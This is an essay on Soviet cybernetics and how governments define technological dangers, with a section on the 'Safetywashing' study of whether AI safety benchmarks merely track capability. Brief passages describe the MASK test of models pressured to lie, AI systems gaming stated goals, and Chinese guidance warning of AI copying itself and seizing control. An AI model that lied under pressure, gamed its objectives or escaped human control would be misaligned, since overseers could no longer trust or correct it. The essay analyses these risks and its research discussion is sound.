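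The choice of definition affected who belonged to the field. A court of law takes in evidence, keeps records and issues judgments, so it processes information in Kolmogorov's sense. Under Lyapunov's definition, someone would have to write out the judge's reasoning as an algorithm before cybernetics could cover the court.

In practice the council let almost everyone in. It began with eight sections: mathematics, engineering, economics, computers, biology, linguistics, reliability theory and a "special" military section. By 1967 it also had sections for chemistry, psychology, energy systems, transport and law, and there was talk of "geological" and "agricultural" cybernetics. According to the Nautilus essay, legal scholars hoped to make their concepts as exact as those of physics. The Academy eventually treated cybernetics as one of the four main divisions of Soviet science.

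Igor Poletaev, an information theorist who had written an early Soviet book on cybernetics, complained in 1964 that loose terminology had led the field away from Wiener's idea and was turning it into an "all-encompassing science of sciences". The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky made the point more cheerfully when he put a letter in the wrong envelope and told Lyapunov that he had made "a complete cybernetics" of it.

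Poletaev was right that spreading across so many subjects harmed the field. An expert on circuit reliability cannot judge a paper on criminal law, so a council that covers both will find it hard to keep weak work out of either. Peters concludes that by the 1970s little united the field except its name and a common interest in computer modelling. In the 1980s the newer word "informatics" replaced "cybernetics".

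### Who found shelter

But the loose definition also protected good research. Geneticists worked under the name "biological cybernetics" while Lysenko still had Khrushchev's support. Structural linguists became "cybernetic linguists", and physiologists who disagreed with Pavlov's followers practised "physiological cybernetics". Ten years earlier, Zheleznov had disguised information theory as a branch of electrical engineering to avoid any association with Wiener, but researchers in trouble now sought that association.

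The economists left the best record of what they gained from official favour. In Stalin's time, critics had driven mathematical methods to the margins of Soviet economics. Gerovitch's essay *Интер-Нет!* describes how these methods returned. The economist Vasilii Nemchinov founded a laboratory for mathematical economics in 1958 and later ran the council's economics section. He and his allies needed two years to arrange a national conference, which the authorities postponed twelve times. It took place in April 1960 and included about 60 papers. A year later more than 40 institutions were doing research in mathematical economics, and by 1967 about 250 organisations were applying cybernetic methods to the economy.

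These figures measure activity, not quality, and some of the 250 had presumably taken up cybernetics for the funding. A strict definition of the field might have kept out serious work too. Poletaev might reply that genetics would probably have met such a definition, since heredity plainly involves the transmission of information. But somebody would have had to apply it, and in 1960 an official strict enough to turn away the lawyers might also have turned away Lysenko's opponents.

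### Kitov's network

The most ambitious proposal in Soviet cybernetics was a national computer network for running the economy. Khrushchev had created a need for something like it in 1957, when he replaced the ministries that managed industry with regional councils. Supplies failed wherever a production chain crossed from one region into another. Moscow set up new committees to repair the damage, and by 1963 the bureaucracy managing industry had almost tripled.

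In January 1959 Kitov, by then scientific head of the Defence Ministry's Computation Centre No. 1, wrote to Khrushchev that the country was losing "huge sums" through bad management. He proposed installing computers in large factories and government departments, connecting them in groups, and then joining the groups into one automated system for the whole economy. He told Khrushchev that the plan would reduce the number of administrators and might allow the government to close entire agencies. He expected the administrators to resist, so he asked for a special body to push the reform through.

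Leonid Brezhnev, then a secretary of the Central Committee, ordered a commission under Berg to study the letter. In December the government called for new computers for planning and statistics, but left out the network.

Kitov had already sent Khrushchev a second, bolder plan that autumn, about 200 pages long and known to specialists as the "Red Book". The armed forces were building computer networks for air defence, missile defence and tracking objects in space. Kitov suggested a single network for military and civilian use, with hidden lines connecting its computing centres. The military would need the network's full capacity only in a war, so economists could use it in peacetime. Peters (2009) writes in *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* that Kitov appears to have been the first person anywhere to propose a national computer network for civilian use.

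In the plan, Kitov also criticised the Defence Ministry for being slow to adopt computers, and the Central Committee sent it to the ministry for an opinion. A commission there rejected it, arguing that one network could not serve both purposes efficiently. In June 1960 the Party expelled Kitov, and he lost his post at the centre he had founded. The charges against him included slandering the leaders of the armed forces and ignoring the leading role of the Party.

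The military's objection had some basis. Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* reports that the officers did not want civilian work on military machines, and elsewhere he suggests that they feared being blamed for the economy's troubles. A shared network would also have given more people access to secret sites. None of this explains why they had to ruin Kitov, who had suggested the network. He thought officials had realised they might lose their jobs.

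Kitov could still publish his ideas after the Party expelled him over the network. In September 1960, three months after his expulsion, the Party's main journal, *Kommunist*, published an article on the network by Kitov, Berg and Lyapunov. They promised that computers would cut the time needed to plan supplies from three or four months to three days, halve the administrative staff and reduce the cost of the supply system to a fifth. The following year Kitov explained the network's benefits in a chapter of Berg's *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, a book timed for the Party's congress.

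Isaak Bruk, who had built the M-1 computer and proposed a hierarchy of computers for economic management in 1956, also lost his position. He remarked that the Party's system of management reacted quickly but had no feedback. Officials at the State Planning Committee, which had taken over his institute, regarded his proposals as a revolt and made him retire.

### Glushkov goes to the Politburo

Viktor Glushkov took up the idea in 1962, the year he became head of a new Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev. His plan, known by its Russian initials OGAS, had three levels: a main computing centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other large cities, and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. They would communicate over existing telephone lines, and any terminal could reach any other. Glushkov also hoped that electronic payments would eventually replace money. He calculated that if planning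 continued to be done on paper, the country would need almost forty times as many planners by 1980.

Glushkov then spent years persuading officials. In memories he dictated in January 1982, reproduced in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010), he said he had to speak to 25 officials before the government would consider a problem, and he put his efficiency as an organiser at 4%.

On 1 October 1970 Viktor Glushkov asked the Politburo to fund his nationwide computer network. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* notes that the Americans had launched ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, a year earlier. Two of the Politburo's leaders were absent. The finance minister, Vasilii Garbuzov, opposed the plan because it would have shifted power from his ministry to the Central Statistical Administration. The Politburo refused to fund the full network. In 1971 the next Party congress approved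 more computer systems for individual enterprises and agencies, but not the network to connect them.

### Why praise was not enough

Peters blames the failure partly on unregulated competition between agencies and their fights over resources. Soviet leaders could praise cybernetics without anyone losing anything, but a network would take something from each agency it connected, such as its data, some of its staff or its power to decide. The agencies could see what they would lose, while the gains from better planning would come later and go to the country as a whole.

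The way the government made decisions helped the agencies that stood to lose from a proposal. When the leaders received a technical proposal, they asked the agencies concerned to comment, so the Defence Ministry could judge a document that attacked it. Agencies could also delay a plan through endless reviews and revisions without opposing it in principle. In the mid-1960s the economists who wanted a civilian network asked the Defence Ministry to share the one it was building. Baltic Worlds quotes the answer: "We are getting as much money for technological development as we ask for." The reply added that the economists were getting nothing, and that if the two sides cooperated, neither would get any money.

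Ministries could meanwhile take the part of the reform that suited them, and the separate systems they built in the 1970s produced a lot of paperwork. The Nautilus essay estimates that about 4 billion documents a year circulated through the Soviet economy in the early 1970s, and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to make an ordinary flat iron.

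Some Western analysts gave technical reasons for the failure, including poor telephone lines, unreliable equipment and a lack of software. Computers were scarce. *Tales of the Mirror World Part 2 From Mainframes to Micros* (2017) cites a count from January 1970 of 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union, 24,000 in Western Europe and 62,500 in the United States. The mathematical economists in Moscow who were supposed to design the national system managed to connect two machines, their own slow Ural and a more powerful BESM-6 in Leningrad. They then gave up the network and concentrated on mathematical models.

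Gerovitch answers that Soviet engineers had overcome harder problems when they built nuclear weapons and spacecraft. This is a fair reply to the claim that the network was technically impossible, but those projects had almost unlimited money and a clear test of success, such as whether a bomb exploded. Nobody had a comparable test for a computer-managed economy, and factory managers who sent Moscow false figures on paper could have sent them over the network too. The Politburo may therefore have been right to hesitate, even if Garbuzov was thinking mainly of his ministry. Some liberals also opposed the plan because they feared it would tighten central control.

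The Americans built ARPANET with a much smaller initial aim, to let research groups share computers, and Gerovitch thinks this may be why it succeeded. It probably also helped that one agency paid for both the network and much of the research it connected, so no finance ministry had to give anything up.

### Copying IBM

At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main series of computers on an American design, the IBM System/360. IBM had announced the 360 in 1964 as a family of machines of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet designers had built many good computers that could not run one another's programs. By copying IBM, the government hoped to get a common standard and a large stock of existing software.

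The decision was reasonable for a country with few programmers, but it meant following a design that the Americans would soon replace. It also pushed aside original work. Lebedev's BESM-6 was a powerful and widely admired computer. Peters dates its production to 1958, which is about ten years too early. Lebedev's institute was still finishing the much slower M-20 that year, and factories began to make the BESM-6 only in the late 1960s. They built about 350 in twenty years.

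One of the successes of Glushkov's institute was the Mir-1, a small computer that IBM bought at an exhibition in London in 1967. Glushkov believed that IBM wanted it as evidence in a patent dispute with American competitors, because the Mir used a method of internal control that one of them had patented in 1963. He remembered it as the only Soviet computer an American company ever bought. Within a few years Soviet factories were making computers modelled on IBM's.

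A common design let more of the country's computers run the same software, which should have made a national network easier to build, but it did little to make ministries share their data.

Peters warns against calling Soviet cybernetics as a whole a success or a failure, because nobody can know what Soviet science or the Soviet economy would have been like without it. His caution is sensible for a field that came to include both genetics and transport law, but the parts can still be judged separately. The network failed by its designers' own standard, as the title of Peters's 2009 paper indicates, while the geneticists got the protection they needed.

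### When "safety" brings rewards

No government has given AI safety the position that cybernetics had in 1961, but by 2024 the word "safety" could attract money and approval. Britain and the United States had founded safety institutes, donors were offering grants, and AI companies published safety scores with their new models. Researchers had reason to describe ordinary work as safety research, much as Soviet chemists had reason to describe theirs as cybernetics.

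*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether the tests used to measure safety could distinguish progress in safety from improvements in a model's general capabilities. The paper defines "safetywashing" as presenting the second as the first, and suggests three ways it happens. People assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher produces must be about safety. Researchers describe their projects in terms that will appeal to grantmakers. Companies report flattering scores to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching, and this is the only one of the three that has to involve cynicism.

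Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single score for general capability. They took 26 chat models and a dozen standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test's results to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results. This score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. A very small Qwen model scored −7.56 and a large Mixtral model 4.85.

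Ren and colleagues then ranked the models on each safety test and used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely that ranking matched the ranking by capability. The correlation is 100% when the rankings are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the top two, it is 80%. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

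| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 33.2% |
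| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half the safety tests they examined closely tracked capability. A company could therefore raise its models' scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Those higher scores would be misleading because, as the bottom rows show, the more capable models were also more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

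Two ways of measuring calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show how the confusion can arise. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and always says it is 90% sure, while another answers 60% correctly and always says it is 60% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, still adds a penalty of p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. The first model gets 0.09 and the second 0.24, so the first looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

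### How far the numbers go

A high correlation does not prove that a safety test is worthless. More capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes, in which case a company that reports this is telling the truth. Ren and colleagues would answer that such problems will shrink anyway as models improve, so safety researchers should work on the ones that will not. That holds only if the improvement continues and nobody is harmed in the meantime.

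Researchers who study how to supervise advanced AI have a better objection. They use tests such as QuALITY to compare two methods of supervision on the same model, and a ranking of different models is weak evidence of whether that comparison is sound. Ren and colleagues reply that people ignore a test's intended use once it becomes popular. Their example is BBQ, a test of social bias. Its creators included a set of unambiguous questions only as a check on the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind reported results on the unambiguous set as a measure of safety. Those results had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

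The study's sample ran from tiny models to fairly large ones, and a correlation across such a wide range may be much weaker among the few leading models that customers compare. Nine of the twelve people who wrote the study worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco with its own views on which safety work matters, and some of the tests that came out well were the Center's. But the idea for the study came from the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, and he had helped to create ETHICS, which came out badly.

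Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who designs a safety test should publish its correlation with capability and aim for a low one. The first proposal would take little effort and would expose a good deal of relabelling. The second needs more care because, as they acknowledge, a low correlation does not make a test good. A test that scored models by tossing a coin would have a correlation of about zero.

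Ren followed his own advice in 2025, when he helped create a test of honesty called MASK. It uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then puts the model under pressure to say something else. A model that gives a wrong answer it believes therefore does not count as lying. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were no more honest. TruthfulQA could not have shown this because it rewards correct answers.

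In its October 2026 review of Anthropic, METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities. A more capable model could do better on half the tests labelled "safety" and still be more dangerous.

After the British and American governments dropped "safety" from the titles of their institutes in 2025, researchers who wanted their support had more reason to talk about "security". The new word could lead to the same confusion. A model that writes fewer faulty programs will probably leave fewer holes for attackers, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in programming as progress in security. Researchers could check for this with the method that Ren and colleagues used in 2024.

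## Which dangers could be named

In *Кому служит кибернетика*, the 1953 attack on cybernetics, "Materialist" began by asking who was to blame for the harm machines did. Some Western sociologists blamed technology for wars, unemployment and economic crises, and wanted to return to a simpler life without it. Others expected technology to resolve the conflicts of capitalism. "Materialist" thought both groups were wrong, because a country's economic system determined how its technology developed, and accused Western writers who called the atomic bomb a "world dictator" of excusing the capitalists.

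This is a sensible point about responsibility, since somebody has to order a bomb or dismiss a worker. But "Materialist" also claimed that socialism gave technology unlimited room to grow and that technological progress completely suited the needs of Soviet society. If the economic system explained every harm, a country with the right system had nothing to fear from its machines. "Materialist" also wrote that computers never made mistakes, although engineers had to work to keep the vacuum tubes running.

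The defenders of cybernetics in 1955 rejected the earlier condemnation of the field but still blamed capitalism for its dangers. Peters (2008), in *Betrothal and Betrayal*, quotes the historian David Holloway, who wrote that the hostile image of capitalism in the early attacks on cybernetics "was now turned to its defense". The defenders used Wiener's warnings as evidence against the West and claimed that the same machines would simply make Soviet workers more productive.

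### Weapons, jobs and human screws

"Materialist" complained in a philosophy journal that Americans used computers to guide long-range missiles. Soviet engineers were working on the same problem, but a Soviet author risked a labour camp for describing their work.

This restriction lasted for decades after cybernetics became respectable. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had in fact misled the satellites. The Soviet public learned of the incident only in the 1990s. When a training exercise set off a false alarm in the American warning system in November 1979, American newspapers reported it within days, so Americans could publicly debate the reliability of their system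 while Soviet citizens could not debate theirs.

Wiener worried about jobs from the start. In a passage of *Cybernetics* that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that union officials were unprepared for questions about "the very existence of labor". By 1964, in the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, he no longer considered unemployment from automation conjecture.

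Soviet leaders openly discussed job losses from automation as a problem for other societies. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum described the opening of an international congress on automatic control in Moscow in June 1960 in *Soviet Cybernetics and Computer Sciences, 1960*. A Soviet deputy premier told the delegates that automation would bring unemployment, retraining and relocation to "certain societies" that were poorly equipped for it. The Western delegates found the welcoming speeches embarrassingly tactless.

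The deputy premier had a reasonable argument. The Soviet government had declared unemployment abolished in 1930, and its factories were usually short of workers, so someone who lost a job to a machine could expect to find another, though it might be worse or a long way off. Soviet authors could also publish the number of jobs a reform would remove if they presented it as a saving, as Kitov and his colleagues had when they promised to halve the administrative staff. From 1967 the Shchekino chemical works cut about 1,000 jobs while raising output, and the Party presented it as an example to other factories.

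The third danger was that people would become parts of a machine. The 1954 dictionary entry accused cyberneticists of wanting this. Yet Peters notes that Wiener's comparison of the modern worker to an automaton fitted Stalin's own attempts to make labour efficient through Taylorism, an American management method that broke jobs into timed movements. At a reception after the victory parade of June 1945, Stalin toasted the ordinary people who were the "screws" of the great machine of state. He meant it as a compliment, and no Soviet philosopher publicly accused him of mechanicism.

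Wiener's fears about power were the hardest to present as problems of capitalism alone. In *Cybernetics* he called the state "stupider than most of its components" and feared that his work would help to concentrate power "in the hands of the most unscrupulous". He did not limit either remark to the United States. Peters argues that these criticisms applied just as well to the Soviet Union, which he compares to a cybernetic system in which Moscow processed the information and censorship removed the "noise".

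The comparison is only partly right, because a system controlled by feedback needs reports of its errors, and censors removed many of those reports too. A thermostat whose sensor always showed the temperature the owner wanted would let the house freeze. Bruk had made much the same criticism of the Party's management.

### The purpose put into the machine

In December 1959 Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago about a danger that did not depend on who owned the machine. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener began by rejecting the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He used checkers programs as his example. The simplest ones score each possible move by adding up fixed weights for advantages such as captured pieces and freedom of movement. A learning program also examines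 past games, works out which weights would have best matched the winning positions, and uses those in the next game.

Suppose a program scores a move as 3a + b, where a is the number of pieces it wins and b is the number of extra moves it opens up. It will choose winning one piece (3 points) over gaining two extra moves (2 points). If the record shows that freedom of movement mattered more than the programmer thought, the formula might become 2a + 2b. The program will then choose the two extra moves (4 points) over the piece (2 points), though nobody told it to change its strategy. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

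He accepted that people might eventually understand everything a machine did, but worried that they would understand it too late because the machine worked much faster than they could follow. He compared its operators to patients with a form of ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. Operators who cannot tell when to press an off switch would likewise get little use from it.

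Speed was most dangerous when the machine had the wrong goal. Wiener retold "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a talisman to wish for £200 and gets the money from his son's employer after a machine at the factory kills the son. Another example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

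His most serious example was a machine that would decide when to launch a nuclear attack. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing "national survival". He concluded that people had better be "quite sure" that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really desired.

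Better engineering does not remove this problem. A thermostat's feedback corrects departures from the target temperature but cannot correct the target itself. If the owner sets the dial to 30 degrees by mistake, a more accurate thermostat will keep the house at 30 degrees more reliably.

Wiener also thought that people wanted their machines to be both intelligent enough to help them and completely obedient, as slaveholders had wanted their slaves to be. He considered these two demands incompatible.

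The bottle factory is Wiener's weakest example, because an ordinary manager would notice the full warehouse long before the six months were over. But he was describing machines that act too quickly and irreversibly for anyone to intervene, which fits missiles much better than bottles. Researchers now study the same problem in AI systems, which can get a high score on the stated goal in ways that defeat its purpose. One user of LessWrong, an online forum where people discussed AI risk long before most of the public had heard of it, was struck by how closely Wiener's article anticipated those discussions (*Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*).

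This danger exists under public ownership too, and Soviet citizens knew a version of it that did not involve computers. Factories often met the planners' targets in useless ways. The satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon of a factory that had met its target for nails, set by weight, by making one gigantic nail. Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers too heavy because output was measured in tonnes. So a Soviet leader could publicly describe people pursuing the stated goal instead of the intended one, but he was less likely to add that a national computer network might pursue a bad target faster and in more factories at once.

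### Wiener in Moscow

Wiener arrived in Moscow about seven weeks after the article came out, to attend the congress on automatic control. The congress drew more than 1,200 scientists from 30 countries, and Fet (2012), in *From the History of Russian Computer Science*, calls it the first on such a scale in the Soviet Union. On 28 June Wiener lectured on brain waves at the Polytechnic Museum. Feigenbaum estimated the audience at 500 to 700 and saw many others turned away. People sat on the stairs, and Wiener had to repeat the lecture on 1 July.

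Most of the questions were about brains and machines. The loudest applause of the evening came when Wiener said he believed that human creativity would always find a higher level than a machine's. Feigenbaum thought the Russians were "clearly gratified". An American audience might have clapped as well, so the applause is weak evidence about Soviet politics. But the Moscow audience heard a more reassuring version of Wiener's opinion than the one he had given in *Science*, where he wrote that the brain would be better at some level "for a long time at least", and that this level might keep moving upwards.

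Soviet editors were also eager to meet Wiener. On 30 June *Literaturnaya gazeta*, which had called cybernetics a science of obscurantists eight years earlier, published a friendly interview with him. The conversation that Fet reproduces is mainly about fiction. Wiener praised the young Soviet scientists he had met and described his novel *The Tempter*, about a conflict between a scientist's ideals and his career, which he called very typical of America. He was also writing a novel about corruption in American television.

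The philosophers who had published "Materialist" invited Wiener to their office on 5 July and printed a record of the discussion. The magazine *Priroda*, in which Aleksandrov had defended the neutrality of mathematics, published a longer conversation with him, "Cybernetics and Humans". It later became an appendix to the second Russian edition of *Cybernetics*.

A letter from the astronomer Viktor Ambartsumian shows how easily a Soviet scientist could treat Wiener's moral questions as foreign. In January 1963 Ambartsumian, president of the Armenian Academy of Sciences, wrote to Wiener that he had greatly enjoyed *The Tempter*. He said that people in his country had "almost forgotten" private companies, so the book had shown him an unfamiliar side of American life. He hoped to arrange a translation for young readers, but Fet reports that it never appeared. Ambartsumian was being polite to a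 foreign colleague and may have thought more than he wrote, since Soviet scientists certainly knew about careers that conflicted with ideals.

Wiener's warnings reached Soviet readers. A Russian translation of *The Human Use of Human Beings* came out in 1958, and one of *God and Golem, Inc.*, which includes the story of the monkey's paw, followed in 1966. A publisher could present such a book as an American's criticism of his own society, but a Soviet engineer who wanted to apply the same argument to a Soviet missile system had no comparable protection.

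### What Soviet doubters could say

Soviet authors disagreed openly about whether machines could think. In his 1961 lecture "Automata and Life", Kolmogorov argued that materialism did not rule out thinking or even living machines. The literary critic Boris Bialik responded with the article "Comrades, Are You Serious?" Sobolev, one of the three mathematicians of 1955, replied that they were serious. The dispute appeared in a popular book on what was possible and impossible in cybernetics.

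Some scientists also resisted the official enthusiasm because they disliked the methods. Aleksandr Napalkov, a physiologist in Moscow who built machine models of learning, told Feigenbaum in 1960 that many of his colleagues opposed this approach. He had to write popular articles and official memos to convince the authorities to support his work. The computer designer Lev Gutenmakher had few doubts. When Feigenbaum mentioned an American forecast that a computer would become chess champion within ten years, Gutenmakher thought it would take less time, though it took until 1997.

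In 1968 the philosopher Evald Ilyenkov published a more fundamental criticism, *On Idols and Ideals*, which opens with a satire about intelligent machines. He argued that thinking belongs to a person living and acting in society, so copying a brain could not reproduce it. Ilyenkov worked at the Academy's Institute of Philosophy, and his criticism appeared while the state was still promoting cybernetics. This suggests that official favour did not silence every objection.

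An argument that machines cannot think is reassuring about only some of the dangers. Wiener's war machine could start a war without thinking as people do if it had a badly chosen goal and control of the missiles.

Fiction writers had more freedom to describe danger. In Anatoly Dneprov's story "Crabs on the Island" (1958), an inventor with a foreign name releases metal crabs that build copies of themselves. He wants them to compete for metal and evolve into a weapon that can devour an enemy's equipment, but they eventually kill him for the metal in his false teeth. As in Wiener's examples, the machines do what they were designed to do, but the scheme is foreign and military. That same year, the brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky published "Spontaneous Reflex", in which a robot built by Soviet scientists wanders out of its laboratory and causes chaos. Soviet authors could therefore depict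 a Soviet machine out of control, at least when the damage was modest.

These examples suggest the Soviet limits were narrower than a general ban on pessimism. People could doubt whether computers were intelligent, laugh at a planner's absurd target or enjoy a story about a runaway robot. It was much harder to publish a factual account of how a Soviet weapon, a ministry's computer or the Party's own system of control might fail.

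### "Woke AI" in Washington

Governments still decide which dangers belong on an official list. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that covers the large language models (the systems behind chatbots) federal agencies buy. Agencies may buy only models that are truthful when users ask for facts and that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If the government cancels a contract because a model breaks these rules, the supplier must pay for its removal.

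Trump supported the order with real failures. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. This referred to Google's Gemini, which Google had stopped from making pictures of people in February 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense. A government department that wants historical facts has good reason to reject such a model, whatever the politics of the person who complains.

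The order also lists concepts that count as DEI when developers build them into a model, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Some claims about these concepts are moral or political, but others are factual. For example, researchers can investigate whether lenders treat equally qualified applicants differently. An official who rejected a well-supported answer because it contained a suspect phrase would be judging it ideologically in the narrow sense. However, the supplier could make a strong reply by citing the order's demand for truthful answers.

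The order's effect depends largely on how agencies apply it. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures. The order allows developers to build in political judgements if users ask for them or can easily find out about them. Developers can show compliance by disclosing their instructions to the model and their test results, a mild requirement that critics of AI companies have often asked for. The risk is that a company with large government contracts will go further than the rules require and train its model to avoid any subject that might annoy an official.

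On the day Trump signed the order, his administration published its AI Action Plan, which told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The framework, first published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of the AI they build or use.

The administration still worried about some of the problems behind these words. The plan called for tests of whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions, which CAISI later carried out. The plan also warned that fake recordings could corrupt evidence in court. It promised to reject "radical climate dogma" but treated electricity for data centres as an urgent problem because the grid might not supply enough. An official could therefore call a false statement a risk if it came from a Chinese model,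 and call a data centre's electricity use a problem if it might cause a power shortage.

### Did the old guidance have politics too?

Supporters of the revision argue that the politics was there already. President Biden's main order on AI, from October 2023, required AI policy to be consistent with his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In its framework, NIST told organisations to prioritise workforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when managing AI risks. A company could reasonably object to being given hiring instructions in a guide to technical risk.

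Defenders of the old wording reply that a more varied team may notice failures that others miss. This is an empirical claim that could hold for some kinds of system but not others. NIST would have done better to show where it holds than to recommend the policy for every organisation.

The complaint is much weaker when applied to the measurement of unequal error rates. In December 2019, during Trump's first term, NIST published tests of facial recognition programs from many developers. When comparing two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Suppose a program wrongly accepts one white impostor in 10,000. In 100,000 attempts by white impostors, it would accept 10, but in the same number of attempts by impostors from a group with the higher error rates, it would accept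 between 100 and 1,000. This is a security problem that should concern even people who oppose diversity programmes.

A careful revision could drop the advice on hiring and keep the tests for unequal errors. Deleting every reference to a disputed term could remove both, because people who measure these errors often use the same words as people who campaign about them. Soviet editors had the same difficulty separating the core of a Western theory from its shell. But the American limits apply to the government's own guidance and purchases. Universities, companies and state governments can keep their own lists, and NIST's earlier reports remain available to anyone who saved a copy.

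### Core socialist values and runaway machines

Chinese rules combine strict political control with an unusually direct official warning about losing control of AI. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values". Their systems may not produce content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system or that harms the country's image. The measures also ban false information and require companies to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and several other characteristics. The measures do not apply to research systems that the public cannot use.

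In September 2024 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework. It warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The framework also covered AI's potential to help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to change employment. The committee published a second version in September 2025 that gave more attention to loss of control. Since 1 January 2026 an amended Cybersecurity Law has also required the state to improve its monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

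| Danger | Trump administration | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Tests models for it | Lists it as a risk |
| Loss of human control | Proposed research on control, but Trump calls a takeover a hoax | Lists it as a risk |
| Discrimination | Told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion | Requires companies to prevent it |
| False information | Told NIST to remove the word "misinformation", but checks Chinese models for it | Bans it |
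| Political bias | Refuses to buy models that favour "ideological dogmas" | Requires "core socialist values" |

A censor and a safety researcher can both want a controllable model. Chinese leaders have political reasons to fear a system that says things they did not approve, and technical work on obedience could serve censorship as well as public safety. Their warnings about loss of control may still be sincere. Loss of control is also easier to discuss because a runaway machine would threaten the Party as much as anyone else. The 2024 framework has no entry for a government that uses AI to watch or silence its own citizens, which is the Chinese counterpart of the power that Wiener feared.

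The official list is also a poor guide to which risks companies must work on hardest. A Chinese technical standard of February 2024 set out how to test a chatbot before its release. The company must draw at least 300 questions from a collection of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes ordinary questions about China's political system and history, so the company cannot pass by making the model silent on politics. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. The governance framework, which describes machines that might seize control from humans, is voluntary and sets no pass mark for preventing such a takeover.

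## How far the Soviet case generalises

Cybernetics was one of several sciences that Soviet critics attacked in the late 1940s and early 1950s, and it fared better than some. Geneticists lost their laboratories and teaching posts, physicists kept the theories they needed, and cosmologists gave up their main subject for about a quarter of a century. The Party judged all these sciences by the same doctrine, so comparing them helps show what protected a science.

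| Science | Political charge | Military value | Protectors | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetics | Idealistic, reactionary Western doctrine | Little, as officials saw it in 1948 | None strong enough to defeat Lysenko | Suppressed in 1948; Lysenko's hold ended in 1965 |
| Nuclear physics | Idealism in quantum mechanics and relativity | Very high | Physicists working on the bomb | Escaped a purge in 1949 |
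| Cosmology | Religion disguised as science | None | None until the 1960s | Largely abandoned, then revived in the 1960s |
| Computing | Comparing people with machines (a charge against cybernetics) | High | The weapons programmes | Computers funded throughout; cybernetics condemned until 1955 |

### Genetics and cosmology

Trofim Lysenko taught that plants and animals pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings, and he rejected modern genetics. His 1948 speech drove genetics out of Soviet universities, although a few laboratories carried on quietly. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist and Lysenko's best-known opponent, had died in prison in 1943.

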